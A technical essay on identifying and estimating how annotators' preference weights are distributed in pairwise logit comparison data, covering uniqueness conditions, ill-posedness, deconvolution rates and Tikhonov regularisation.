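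According to *Real Analytic Discrete Choice Models of Demand*, the 2012 paper also shows that P is real analytic if the weights are bounded. A real analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, so its values in one small region determine its values everywhere else. That makes it possible to learn the whole of P from a narrow range of comparisons. It doesn't help with opposite tastes, because the three populations in the table have the same P everywhere.

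In *Identification of the Distribution of Random Coefficients*, Kim (2014) uses analytic functions to prove uniqueness for many models, including the binary logit. The result can't apply to a bare comparison with probability σ(x'β), because a population split 50–50 between opposite tastes produces the same choice probabilities as an indifferent one. It can hold for the binary logit if a constant is added. If the probability is σ(a + x'β), with the same non-zero a for everyone, opposite tastes no longer cancel.

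Annotators could supply such a constant by accident. If they all lean towards whichever response appears first, with a = 1, then 73% choose the first when two responses have the same features. If the first response is longer, and length contributes a reward difference of 1.5 for half the annotators and −1.5 for the other half, the share falls to 65%. It would stay at 73% if the annotators were indifferent to length, so the shared bias makes their disagreement detectable. The developer can use this only if they record the display order. If the order is random and unrecorded, the bias averages out and the two populations look the same.

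### A feature with the same weight for everyone

Few developers would want to rely on a bias of that kind, but they can get the same effect from a feature that everyone weighs equally. Let w be the gap in accuracy, γ the weight that every annotator puts on it, and z the gaps in the other features, with varying weights β. Then

P(w, z) = E[σ(γw + z'β)].

We differentiate at a pair in which one response is more accurate and the other features are equal. The second derivatives with respect to z are σ''(γw) E[β_jβ_k] for any two features j and k. σ'' is zero at γw = 0 but about −0.091 at γw = 1, where dividing by it gives the second moments, including the link between tastes for length and caution.

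An accuracy gap gives the most information about second moments when γw is about 1.32, because the size of σ'' is greatest there. At that value, 79% of annotators would choose the more accurate option if only accuracy mattered. The third derivative of the logistic function is zero at the same point, so a developer who used only that gap would get no direct information about third moments. Using a range of accuracy gaps avoids this problem. Allen and Rehbeck report that the 2012 paper reached a similar conclusion for a fixed constant, namely that the values at which some derivative vanishes have measure zero, so a value chosen at random would almost never be one of them.

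Another approach fixes z and varies w instead of using moments. Each annotator chooses the first response when γw plus z'β plus a logistic shock is positive, so the share who choose it, as a function of w, gives the distribution of z'β plus the shock. Removing the shock is another deconvolution, with a unique answer because the characteristic function of the logistic distribution, πt/sinh(πt), is never zero. This gives the distribution of z'β for any z.

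The last step uses a theorem of Cramér and Wold from 1936. If we know the one-dimensional distribution of z'β, called a projection, for every z, we know the joint distribution of β. This is because the characteristic function of β at the point z is E[exp(iz'β)], which depends only on the distribution of z'β, and a characteristic function determines its distribution.

Knowing the projection for each feature separately isn't enough to determine the distribution. In both populations at the start of this section, the weight on length is 1 for half of people and −1 for the other half, and so is the weight on caution. The populations differ in the sum of the two weights, which is 2 or −2 for everyone in the first and 0 for everyone in the second. To tell them apart, we need pairs whose responses differ in both length and caution.

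Ichimura and Thompson also used the Cramér–Wold theorem. If everyone's weight on the first feature, β₁, is positive, we can divide each person's utilities by their β₁ without changing their choices. Everyone then has a weight of 1 on the first feature, and the argument above gives the joint distribution of the other weights divided by β₁.

Allen and Rehbeck explain why assuming a common weight is stronger than assuming a common sign when the noise is independent of the weights. Dividing each person's utility by β₁ gives everyone the same weight on accuracy, but it also divides the shock by β₁. Someone who cares a lot about accuracy then has less noise than someone who hardly cares, so a single logistic curve no longer describes them both. A common weight therefore rules out differences in how strongly people prefer accuracy, which a common sign allows. The common-weight assumption is a special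 case of the half-space condition, where c selects the accuracy weight and c'β = γ > 0 for everyone. If γ is negative, we reverse the sign of c.

With the stronger assumption, a developer can use a much narrower range of comparisons. Since γw shifts everyone's reward difference by the same amount, and the logistic function is analytic and bounded in a strip around the real line, P is real analytic in w whatever the distribution of β. The values of P over a small range of accuracy gaps therefore determine P at every accuracy gap. The Cramér–Wold step requires every direction of z but not every size, because the distribution of 0.1z'β also gives that of z'β. So with logistic noise and a common weight, small differences determine f without the Carleman condition.

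Large gaps become necessary again if we don't know the shape of the noise. *A Note on Nonparametric Identification of Distributions of Random Coefficients* (Fox, 2017) shows this with a case where w is the only feature and its weight is 1. The share who reject the first option at gap w is the probability that the shock is below −w. Unless the analyst knows the noise curve, the data give no information about shocks larger than the largest gap. Fox's theorem therefore requires unlimited variation in w, though the other features need only vary within an open region. It also requires that moments determine the distribution.

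Pairs that differ only in accuracy provide a check on the common-weight assumption. Under that assumption, P(w, 0) should equal σ(γw) exactly, and any one of these pairs with w ≠ 0 gives γ. If P(w, 0) follows that curve at every w, no other distribution of weights on accuracy can explain it. For instance, a group with weight −γ would lower the curve's upper limit below 100%. The check is less decisive in a real dataset, because a modest spread in weights barely changes the curve.

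### A shared sign in place of independence

The half-space condition can also make the moment argument work without full support or independent weights. The proof below combines the two approaches and is a derivation, not a published theorem. Suppose β₁, the weight on accuracy, is positive for everyone, and f satisfies the Carleman condition. Comparisons between responses that differ only slightly determine all the odd moments of f.

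Now imagine a reweighted population in which each annotator counts in proportion to β₁, so that someone with a weight of 2 on accuracy counts twice as much as someone with a weight of 1. Its density is

h(b) = b₁f(b) / E[β₁].

The average of β₂² in this population is E[β₁β₂²]/E[β₁]. Both expectations are odd moments of f, so we know them. We also know every other even moment of h, because multiplying an even product of weights by β₁ makes it odd. These moments determine the even part of h, because the Carleman condition carries over from f to h. No two people in the population have exactly opposite weights, so h is twice its even part wherever b₁ > 0, and zero elsewhere. Dividing h by b₁ and rescaling the result to integrate to 1 gives f.

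The second moment of h is the same ratio that Bajari and colleagues use under independence. When independence fails, this ratio gives an average of β₂² with extra weight on annotators who care more about accuracy. Suppose half of annotators have weights (2, 1) on accuracy and length, and half have (1, 0). The true average of β₂² is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.67, because the annotators who care about length also care more about accuracy. The shared sign lets us undo this reweighting.

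The correction uses the whole distribution h, and therefore every odd moment, whereas assuming independence gives E[β₂²] from two derivatives. Suppose half of annotators have a weight of 0.5 on length and half have 1.5, and we know only that all the weights are positive. The first and third moments are 1 and 1.75. These two moments are compatible with any variance between 0 and about 0.32, while the true variance is 0.25. Higher odd moments narrow the range to 0.25, but each one requires a higher derivative of P.

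| Assumption | Comparisons required | What it buys | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone values some feature, or mixture of features, in the same direction | Gaps of every size, in every combination | All of f, with no condition on its moments if the noise is logistic | Some people dislike the feature or don't care about it; features are bounded or yes-or-no |
| The same shared direction, plus logistic noise and the Carleman condition | Small gaps around zero | All of f, including links between tastes | As above; the noise has another shape; preferences have very heavy tails |
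| All weights are independent, plus logistic noise and the Carleman condition | Small gaps around zero | All of f, if at least two weights have asymmetric distributions | Tastes are linked, in which case the answer can be wrong without any sign of it in the data |
| One weight is independent of the rest and has a non-zero mean, plus logistic noise and the Carleman condition | Small gaps around zero | The joint distribution of the other weights | That weight is related to other tastes, or averages zero |
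| One feature has the same non-zero weight for everyone, plus logistic noise | Small gaps, including some in that feature | The joint distribution of all the other weights, with no condition on its moments | People care about the feature to different degrees; the noise has another shape |

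## Why small errors in choice rates become large errors in the distribution

The uniqueness results assume that we know P exactly. A developer instead measures shares from a finite number of answers, so each share is slightly off. How useful the shares are depends on how much a small error in P can change the estimate of f.

### Hadamard's three conditions

Jacques Hadamard defined a problem as well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and depends continuously on the data. Continuity means that we can keep the change in the solution as small as we like by keeping the change in the data small enough. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. A shared sign or a common weight ensures uniqueness, but not existence or continuity.

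Existence fails when measured shares replace P, because chance variation can leave no f that fits them exactly. Suppose everyone puts a weight of 1 on accuracy. The share choosing the first response must then rise with its accuracy advantage, but by no more than 25 percentage points per unit, because nobody's logistic curve is steeper than that. If 14 out of 20 annotators choose the first response at one advantage and 12 out of 20 at a slightly larger one, no f fits both shares exactly. A best-fitting f may not exist either. Li, Zhang and Bing (2026) point out in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* that the likelihood can keep increasing as some of the weights grow without bound, so they cap the size of the weights.

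Continuity is harder to restore. Gautier and Kitamura prove that it fails in the noise-free model because the hemispherical transform is compact. An operator turns one function into another, as averaging over annotators turns f into P. It is compact if any infinite list of inputs of limited size contains an infinite sub-list whose outputs converge. For example, the waves on the circle with 1, 3, 5 and more peaks, all of the same height, are equally far from one another. The transform multiplies the height of the wave with n peaks by 2/n, so the outputs approach zero as n grows. An inverse would have to send these nearly identical outputs back to inputs that are far apart, so it cannot be continuous.

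The logistic average is also compact if preference strength is bounded. The argument needs infinitely many waves, so it doesn't apply if the analyst allows only a finite list of annotator types, such as ten possible weights on length. The inverse is then continuous, provided f is unique, but it may still magnify errors enormously. Annotators with length weights of 1 and 1.1 never differ by much more than 2 percentage points in how often they choose a response, however much the two responses differ in length. Escanciano (2020), in *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity*, compares this to multicollinearity, where a regression can't divide an effect between two variables that are almost perfectly correlated.

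### Removing the logistic blur

With one varying preference, we can calculate how much the errors grow. Keep the weight of 1 on accuracy for everyone (the common-weight condition), and show annotators pairs in which the first response is 100 words shorter than the second but more accurate by w. An annotator whose weight on length is t loses t from the missing words and gains w from the accuracy, so they are indifferent when w = t. Call t their threshold, and let g now stand for the density of thresholds in the population. Then

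P(w) = ∫ σ(w − t) g(t) dt,

and differentiating gives

P′(w) = ∫ ℓ(w − t) g(t) dt,

where ℓ = σ(1 − σ) is the density of the logistic distribution. The slope of the choice curve is therefore g convolved with ℓ, meaning that it is g after logistic noise has blurred it. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so it hides any feature of g much narrower than that.

We can treat g as a sum of waves, where a wave with frequency ω repeats every 2π/ω units. Low-frequency waves form the broad outline of g, and high-frequency waves add detail, such as whether a hump is actually two humps. Convolution with ℓ keeps each wave's frequency but multiplies its height by πω/sinh(πω), where sinh(u) = (e^u − e^(−u))/2. Deconvolution undoes this blur by dividing each height by the same factor.

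| Frequency ω | Wave repeats every | Blurring multiplies its height by | Inversion multiplies errors in P′ by | Error in g if P has a ripple of 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 units | 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 3.1 units | 0.023 | 43 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 2.1 units | 0.0015 | 660 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 units | 0.00009 | 11,000 | 46 |

A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 has a peak height of 0.4. A ripple of a tenth of a percentage point in the choice shares barely changes this curve at ω = 1 but visibly distorts it at ω = 2. At ω = 3, the error is five times as tall as the curve's peak.

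Collecting more data moves this boundary very slowly. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, while each extra unit of frequency multiplies the error by about e^π, or 23. Recovering one more unit of frequency with the same error therefore takes about e^(2π), or 535, times as many comparisons.

### One broad group or two

Suppose half of annotators have length weights clustered around 0.5 and the other half around 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. In a second population, the weights follow a single bell curve with the same mean, 1, and the same overall standard deviation, 0.56. The first distribution has two peaks and a dip at 1, where the second has its only peak.

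If the first response is 100 words shorter, the two populations choose it at rates that differ by at most about 0.05 percentage points, whatever its accuracy advantage. The two distributions have the same mean and variance, and both are symmetric, so their third moments match too. They first differ in their fourth moments, which have little effect on such a blurred choice-rate curve.

A larger gap in length makes the difference easier to see, because it spreads out the accuracy advantages that different annotators need while the noise stays the same. An annotator with a length weight of 1.5 needs an accuracy advantage of 1.5 to accept a response that is 100 words shorter, but 6 to accept one that is 400 words shorter. The last column below gives the number of comparisons that would reduce the sampling error to half the difference, if the developer makes all of them at the most informative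 accuracy gap.

| First response is shorter by | Distance between the two groups' thresholds | Largest difference in choice share | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.5 | 0.004 points | over 500 million |
| 100 words | 1 | 0.05 points | 3 million |
| 200 words | 2 | 0.5 points | 32,000 |
| 400 words | 4 | 2.5 points | 1,200 |

Small gaps are enough to identify f, but learning it from them takes a very large number of comparisons. A developer who can choose the response pairs will learn more from strong contrasts, as long as rewards stay linear over the longer range. They might not, since someone who minds an extra 100 words might not mind the next 300 three times as much. Suitable pairs also have to exist. In the last row, a pair is most informative when the shorter response has an accuracy advantage of about 2.4 or 5.6.

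These figures are optimistic because they apply only to choosing between two populations that the developer has already described in full. Estimating g without such candidates also requires ruling out every other shape.

### Good predictions from a poor distribution

P itself is easy to estimate. Li and colleagues leave f unspecified and choose the distribution that makes the recorded answers most probable. If the weights and feature differences are bounded, the mean squared error of their estimate of P from n comparisons shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, which is the usual rate when P depends on only a few unknown numbers.

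Over a bounded range, a polynomial of modest degree approximates the logistic curve very closely. Averaging over annotators gives another polynomial of the same degree, so a few coefficients describe the choice rates P accurately, whatever the preference distribution f is. Relatively few comparisons are enough to estimate these coefficients well, but the comparisons contain very little other information about f.

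A developer therefore can't validate an estimate of f by checking how well it predicts new choices from similar pairs. In the example with the 100-word gap, a model that wrongly assumes a single group would predict almost as well as the true distribution. A close fit doesn't guarantee a sensible estimate either. Dunker, Mendoza and Reale (2021), in *Regularized Maximum Likelihood Estimation for the Random Coefficients Model*, warn that maximising the likelihood over all densities leads to overfitting. They study numerical outcomes rather than choices, and describe how an unpenalised fit on a grid tends to be zero at most points and large at a few. An analyst could easily mistake those spikes for distinct groups of people.

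Estimating a single number instead of the whole distribution doesn't always avoid the problem. Escanciano shows that in the mixed logit, if f can have any shape, the share of people whose weight is below some cutoff has an infinite efficiency bound, so no regular estimator of that share has an error that shrinks like 1/√n, the usual rate for a poll. The same is true of the median weight and other quantiles.

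The proof uses the fact that a population average can have an ordinary 1/√n estimator only if the function being averaged can be built by adding up people's answer probabilities. Those probabilities vary smoothly with β, so their sum cannot have a jump. The share who dislike length is the average of a function that jumps from 1 to 0 where the weight on length crosses zero, so it has no such estimator. Analysts can restore the usual rate by assuming that f is a bell curve or has a few fixed types, but Escanciano notes that such assumptions may be too strong.

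### What changes without the logistic assumption

If annotators answered without random error, P(w) would be the share of people with thresholds below w, and g would be its slope. This step is also unstable, because a small, rapid wiggle in P has steep sides. But taking the slope multiplies the height of a wave with frequency ω only by ω, so the error grows in proportion to the frequency instead of exponentially.

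Undoing the hemispherical transform also amplifies finer waves more, but the amplification grows much more slowly than in the logistic problem. On the circle, it amplifies a wave with nine peaks nine times as much as a wave with one, while in the logistic problem the amplification grows about 3,000-fold between ω = 1 and ω = 4. Gautier and Kitamura show that, in general, the transform shrinks a wave of frequency n (n peaks on the circle) in proportion to n^(−d/2), where d is the number of features plus one for the random shock. The exponent d/2 is called the degree of ill-posedness.

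A model with weaker assumptions about the noise is easier to invert because its target is the distribution of shocks and weights together. In the accuracy example, this means recovering the distribution of threshold plus shock, whose density is P′(w). An analyst using the logit wants the distribution of thresholds alone, and removing the shock makes the errors grow exponentially.

The distribution a developer needs depends on what the shock represents. If it represents momentary inattention, a distribution that includes it exaggerates how much people's tastes differ, and may merge two groups with different tastes into a single peak. In that case, solving the easier problem does not replace solving the harder one.

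### Mild and severe ill-posedness

*On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Deconvolution Problems* (Fan, 1991) showed that smoother noise makes deconvolution harder. The problem is mildly (or moderately) ill-posed if the noise shrinks waves in proportion to a power of their frequency, as double-exponential noise does, and severely ill-posed if it shrinks them exponentially with frequency, as normal noise does. *Sharp optimality and some effects of dominating bias in density deconvolution* (Butucea and Tsybakov, 2004) lists the logistic distribution among the exponential cases.

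Lacour, in *Rates of convergence for nonparametric deconvolution*, tabulates the best possible rates. Let δ be roughly the number of derivatives that g has. If the noise shrinks waves like ω^(−γ), the average squared error in g can fall no faster than

n^(−2δ/(2δ + 2γ + 1)).

If it shrinks them like e^(−bω^s), the best rate is

(ln n)^(−2δ/s),

and s = 1 for logistic noise. Take δ = 1. With double-exponential noise, where γ = 2, the typical error (the square root of the squared error) falls like n^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as much data. With logistic noise it falls like 1/ln n, so halving it means squaring the sample size. A developer who starts with 10,000 observations would need 100 million to halve the error and 10¹⁶ to halve it again.

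These formulas apply when a statistician sees each person's threshold plus shock as a number. An annotator's answer reveals only whether that number is below w. Anyone who saw the number could work out the answer, so the answer can't contain more information, and the logarithmic limit also applies to pairwise comparisons for any fixed gap in length. Simpler targets have the same limit. In a 1988 technical report on the same problem, Fan found that even the share of people below a cutoff can be estimated only at a logarithmic rate under noise of this kind.

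Butucea and Tsybakov argue against reading such results too pessimistically. A logarithmic rate applies to the worst-case density with a given number of derivatives, and the true density is often much smoother. If its high-frequency waves are exponentially small, failing to recover them adds little error, and the total error falls faster than any power of 1/ln n.

If, for example, the thresholds follow a logistic distribution whose spread is c times that of the noise, Lacour's results imply that the squared error falls like n^(−c/(1 + c)), apart from logarithmic factors. This rate is n^(−1/2) when the thresholds are as spread out as the noise, and n^(−1/6) when they are a fifth as spread out. The distribution of thresholds is therefore easier to recover when annotators disagree widely.

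However, an analyst can't confirm from the comparisons that g is this smooth, because the blur hides the waves that would show if it weren't. An analyst who relies on smoothness therefore has to assume it, for example by penalising rough solutions.

### What each extra feature costs

For the problem without a known noise curve, Gautier and Kitamura give a typical error of

N^(−s/(2s + 2d − 1)),

where N is the number of comparisons, s is now the number of derivatives that f has, and d is again the number of features plus one. We can check this by counting waves. Suppose the analyst keeps waves up to frequency T and drops the rest. In d dimensions the directions form a sphere of dimension d − 1, which has about T^(d−1) waves up to that frequency. Inversion multiplies the variance of the finest ones by about T^d, so the total variance is about T^(2d−1)/N. Dropping the other waves adds a squared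 error of about T^(−2s). The two are equal when T^(2s+2d−1) = N, and the typical error, T^(−s), is then the rate above.

Gautier and Le Pennec (2017), in *Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model by needlet thresholding*, prove that no method can beat this rate for every density of the given smoothness. Their method achieves the rate up to logarithmic factors without requiring s as an input. With s = 2, the rate has the following consequences.

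| Varying features | Typical error falls like | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N^(−2/7) | 11 times as much | 3,200 times |
| 2 | N^(−2/9) | 23 times | 32,000 times |
| 3 | N^(−2/11) | 45 times | 320,000 times |
| 5 | N^(−2/15) | 181 times | 32 million times |
| 10 | N^(−2/25) | 5,800 times | 3 trillion times |

Each extra feature doubles the data needed to halve the error, because it adds waves to estimate and increases the degree of ill-posedness. A developer can reduce the dimension d by letting only two or three weights vary between annotators and fixing each of the others at one value for everyone, an option that Gautier and Kitamura discuss.

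In severely ill-posed problems, the number of features often drops out of the convergence rate. *Adaptive estimation in the linear random coefficients model when regressors have limited variation* (2019) reports this for a model with numerical outcomes. The highest usable frequency there grows only like ln n, so the extra waves that come with more features add only powers of ln n to the variance. These powers matter little beside the exponential amplification as n grows, but they still add to the error in a sample of realistic size.

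In simulations with smooth populations, the error falls faster as data is added. Gautier and Le Pennec tested their method with two features and a random shock, on one population with a single peak and another with two well-separated groups containing 30% and 70% of people. With 1,000 observations, the typical error was 60% of the overall size of the density for the single peak and 82% for the two groups. With 10,000, it was 21% and 29%. Halving the error for the two groups took four to five times as much data, far less than the 23 times in the table, because the simulated densities have derivatives of every order. Gautier and Kitamura recovered the locations of two peaks from only 500 simulated choices. In both studies, the target included the shock, so the methods didn't have to remove any logistic blur.

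The simulated feature gaps in the later study were also unusually informative. Gautier and Le Pennec spread them evenly over all directions, which produces some enormous gaps. In the earlier analysis, Gautier and Kitamura's simplest version of the rate requires gaps with tails at least as heavy as those of a Cauchy distribution, for which the average size is infinite. With thinner tails, their guaranteed rate is slower. Gaps between real responses aren't that large, so annotation data are less informative than the data behind these results.

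## How Tikhonov regularisation works and what it costs

Exact inversion magnifies errors because it divides each wave in the data by its blurring factor, however small that factor is. Tikhonov regularisation limits the damage by accepting a slightly worse fit. Let A be the averaging operation that turns a distribution f into a choice function P, and let P̂ be the choice shares a developer has measured. The Tikhonov estimate is the f that minimises

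‖Af − P̂‖² + α‖f − f₀‖².

The first term is the misfit, the squared gap between the predicted and measured shares. The second is the penalty, the squared distance between f and a reference distribution f₀ that the analyst picks in advance. If f₀ is zero, the penalty is the squared size of f. The penalty strength α, a positive number, sets how much misfit the analyst will accept to keep the estimate close to f₀. A very large α keeps the estimate near f₀ whatever the annotators answered, while a very small α lets it fit the sampling noise.

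The method is named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, and statisticians call a version of it ridge regression. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) derives a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the errors in P̂ are normal with variance σ², and the analyst's prior for each component of f is normal, centred on f₀, with variance τ². The most probable f given the data is then the Tikhonov estimate with α = σ²/τ², so α should be larger when the data are noisier or the prior is narrower.

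### The filter

The quantity to minimise is quadratic in f and has exactly one lowest point. Setting its derivative to zero gives

(A\*A + αI)f = A\*P̂ + αf₀,

where A\* is the adjoint of A (the transpose, if A is a matrix) and I is the identity. Solving for f gives

f̂ = f₀ + (A\*A + αI)⁻¹A\*(P̂ − Af₀).

Exact inversion is impossible or unstable because some eigenvalues of A\*A are zero or nearly zero. Adding αI raises every eigenvalue by α, so the inverse always exists.

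The singular value decomposition of A shows what happens to each part of f. It matches each pattern v in the distribution with a pattern u in the choice shares, so that Av = su, where the number s is a singular value. In the deconvolution problem the patterns are waves and s is the blurring factor. (Waves on the whole line form a continuum instead of a list, but the same calculation applies at each frequency.) Suppose the true f contains an amount c of some pattern, the reference contains c₀, and the measured component is sc + e, where e is an error. The estimate then contains

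ĉ = [s²/(s² + α)]c + [α/(s² + α)]c₀ + [s/(s² + α)]e.

The first two coefficients add up to one, so apart from the error, the estimate is a weighted average of the truth and the reference. The coefficient s²/(s² + α) is the Tikhonov filter. It is close to 1 when s² is much larger than α, exactly one half when s² = α, and zero when s = 0. The other coefficient, α/(s² + α), is the fraction of the gap between c and c₀ that remains as bias even if the data are perfect.

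The last coefficient, s/(s² + α), multiplies the error e. Exact inversion would multiply e by 1/s, which grows without limit as s approaches zero. The regularised multiplier is at most 1/(2√α), because (s − √α)² can't be negative and so s² + α ≥ 2s√α. It reaches this maximum at s = √α. It is lower for larger s, because those components need less amplification, and for smaller s, because the filter suppresses them. With α = 0.0001, no error grows more than 50-fold.

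### The logistic blur again

We return to the problem where everyone puts the same weight on accuracy and we estimate the density g of annotators' thresholds from the slope of the choice curve. We set f₀ = 0. The table shows how much of each wave in g regularisation preserves, and the error in the estimate of g caused by a ripple of 0.1 percentage points in the choice shares.

| Frequency ω | Signal kept, α = 10⁻⁴ | Error in g, α = 10⁻⁴ | Signal kept, α = 10⁻⁸ | Error in g, α = 10⁻⁸ |
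|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.004 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.07 | 100% | 0.085 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.04 | 99.6% | 2.0 |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 0.004 | 43% | 20 |

Setting α to 10⁻⁴ reduces the error at ω = 4 from 46 to 0.004, but only by removing almost all of that wave, including the signal, from the estimate.

We can define the cut-off as the frequency at which half the signal survives, which is where the blurring factor equals √α. For α = 10⁻⁴, the cut-off is about 2.32. Reducing α to 10⁻⁸ raises it only to about 3.95, because √α falls a hundredfold and the blurring factor shrinks roughly twentyfold with each unit of frequency. The same reduction raises the cap on noise amplification from 50 to 5,000.

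This makes it hard to distinguish the one broad group of annotators from the two narrower ones compared earlier. With two groups centred on length weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the true density is 0.80 at each peak and 0.22 in the dip between them. If the developer knows the choice curve perfectly for a gap of 100 words and uses α = 10⁻⁴, the estimate has a single peak of 0.55 at a weight of 1, where the true density has its dip. For the population with one broad group, the estimate has a peak of 0.57 in the same place. The two estimates look almost the same because the dip consists mostly of waves with frequencies above 3. Even with α = 10⁻⁸ and perfect data, the estimate for the two groups peaks at 1.

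An analyst who sees one smooth hump can't conclude that annotators form one group, because the penalty would have produced the hump whether or not they did.

### Balancing bias against noise

Let f_α be the estimate that exact data would give, and let δ = ‖P̂ − P‖ be the size of the error in the measured shares. Then

‖f̂ − f‖ ≤ ‖f_α − f‖ + δ/(2√α).

The first term is the bias, which shrinks as α falls, and the second is the noise, which grows. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) uses this split throughout its theory. *Lecture note on inverse problems and reconstruction methods* (2024) shows that on a finite grid the multiplier on the noise also can't exceed 1 divided by the smallest non-zero singular value, though this second cap is usually too large to help when the grid is fine.

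If f is identified, the estimate converges to it as δ goes to zero, provided that α also goes to zero but more slowly than δ². *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives α = δ as a simple choice that works. But convergence can be arbitrarily slow. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* proves that when the inverse is discontinuous, no method can guarantee a rate of convergence for every f, so guaranteeing a rate requires an assumption about f.

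The usual assumption is a source condition. It requires that

f − f₀ = (A\*A)^(ν/2) w, with ‖w‖ ≤ ρ,

for some function w and positive numbers ν and ρ. In terms of components, the part of f − f₀ with singular value s must equal s^ν times the matching part of w. So f may differ from f₀ a great deal in patterns that A transmits well, but only slightly in patterns that A nearly erases. In patterns that A erases completely, f and f₀ must agree. A larger ν makes the condition stricter.

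On the circle, where the nth odd wave has a singular value proportional to 1/n, the condition amounts to ordinary smoothness: f − f₀ needs roughly ν derivatives. For ν up to 2, the bias is at most ρα^(ν/2), so the total error is at most

ρα^(ν/2) + δ/(2√α).

This error bound is smallest when α = (δ/(2νρ))^(2/(ν+1)), and it is then proportional to δ^(ν/(ν+1)) ρ^(1/(ν+1)). If the developer keeps collecting answers on the same pairs, δ falls like 1/√n. Halving the error bound then takes 16 times as many answers with ν = 1, and 8 times as many with ν = 2. No other method has a better worst-case guarantee under the same source condition, apart from a constant factor.

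Tikhonov's method stops improving at ν = 2, where the error is proportional to δ^(2/3), even if f is smoother than that. Even when a pattern has s = 1 and so appears clearly in the data, the estimate loses a share α/(1 + α) of it, or about α. Extra smoothness in f doesn't change this loss, so the bias can't fall faster than in proportion to α. Balancing α against δ/√α makes both α and the error proportional to δ^(2/3).

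Hofmann and Plato (2017), in *On ill-posedness concepts, stable solvability and saturation*, state the limit for f₀ = 0, where only a true solution of zero allows a faster rate. They credit the proof for compact operators to Groetsch and a more general proof to Neubauer. *Global Saturation of Regularization Methods for Inverse Ill-Posed Problems* (2010) treats this limit, called saturation, for regularisation methods in general. A method that keeps every component with s² ≥ α intact and drops the rest avoids saturation.

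For the logistic problem, the source condition is a much bigger concern than saturation. With f₀ = 0 and ν = 1, it requires g to be some other function blurred by logistic noise. A density with only a few derivatives fails the condition for every positive ν, because its Fourier components shrink far more slowly with frequency than the blurring factors do. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* points to weaker, logarithmic source conditions for such cases. The bias then falls only as a power of 1/ln(1/α), consistent with the logarithmic rates for deconvolution.

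A bell curve satisfies the condition for every ν, but ρ can be very large. For the single broad group, with a standard deviation of 0.56, ρ is about 120,000 when ν = 1, although the density's norm is only 0.71. For this bound to guarantee an error below 0.1, the developer would have to measure the slope of the choice curve with an error of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The rate is correct, but a developer can learn little from it about any dataset they could collect.

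Babii and Florens (2017), in *Is Completeness Necessary?*, give a version of the error bound for random sampling errors. When A is known, the average squared error is at most a constant times

δₙ/α + α^min(β,2),

where δₙ is the average squared error in the data and β plays the role of ν. The minimum in the exponent is saturation again. If the analyst has to estimate A as well, their bound gains extra terms, one of which depends on the part of f that A erases. In the annotation problem A follows from the logistic rule, so these terms vanish only if that rule is right.

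### The algorithm on a grid

The closed form has a practical drawback, which is that nothing stops f̂ from being negative in places. A common remedy is to work with a finite list of annotator types and constrain their shares directly:

1. Choose R candidate weight vectors β₁, …, β_R, for example every combination of ten length weights and ten caution weights.
2. For each answer i and each type r, compute zᵢᵣ = σ(xᵢ'βᵣ), the probability that an annotator of that type picks the first response.
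3. Set yᵢ to 1 if the annotator picked the first response and to 0 otherwise.
4. Find the shares θ₁, …, θ_R that minimise (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σᵣ θᵣzᵢᵣ)² + α Σᵣ (θᵣ − θᵣ⁰)², subject to every θᵣ ≥ 0 and Σᵣ θᵣ = 1.

Here N is the number of answers and θᵣ⁰ is the reference share of type r. The developer can fit the individual answers directly, without first computing choice shares, because each yᵢ equals P(xᵢ) plus an error that averages zero. The model is linear in the unknown shares, so the problem is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves without stopping at a merely local minimum.

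The cap on noise survives the constraints. Suppose two datasets use the same comparisons, their measured shares differ by e, and the resulting estimates differ by d. Combining the conditions for each estimate to be the best one allowed gives

‖Ad‖² + α‖d‖² ≤ ‖Ad‖ ‖e‖.

Since ‖Ad‖ ‖e‖ − ‖Ad‖² is never more than ‖e‖²/4, it follows that ‖d‖ ≤ ‖e‖/(2√α), as before.

Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proposed the unpenalised version, with α = 0, in 2011. In *Nonparametric Estimation of the Random Coefficients Model*, Heiss, Hetzenecker and Osterhaus (2019) explain that it tends to give most types a share of exactly zero because requiring non-negative shares to sum to one works like the penalty in the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. In their examples from economics, a study of demand for broadband gave positive shares to 53 of 8,626 possible types of consumer, one of pension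 plans in Chile to 194 of 83,251, and one of firms' responses to air-pollution rules to at most 5 of 10,001.

When several types make nearly the same choices, the unpenalised method assigns their combined share to one of them more or less arbitrarily. Suppose 30% of annotators have a length weight of 1 and 30% have a weight of 1.1. Moving the second group into the first changes no choice probability by more than 0.7 percentage points, so sampling error can easily produce an estimate of 60% and 0%. The squared penalty favours the even split because it is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 for that split and 0.6² = 0.36 for the estimate of 60% and 0%.

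Heiss and colleagues impose the penalty as a cap on the sum of squared shares, leaving out one share that the others determine. Their error bound shows that a stronger penalty adds bias but also raises the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that the method has to invert. Raising this eigenvalue matters most when neighbouring types are hard to tell apart, as they are on a fine grid.

Because the shares sum to one, Σθᵣ² differs from Σ(θᵣ − 1/R)² only by a constant, so penalising the size of the shares is the same as pulling them towards equality. An analyst who sets no reference has in effect chosen a uniform one. The strength of the penalty also depends on how fine the grid is. A type's share is its density times the volume of its grid cell, so making the grid finer without changing α weakens the penalty on the density. Dividing the penalty by the cell volume prevents this.

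Instead of penalising size, an analyst can penalise roughness by minimising

‖Af − P̂‖² + α‖Lf‖²,

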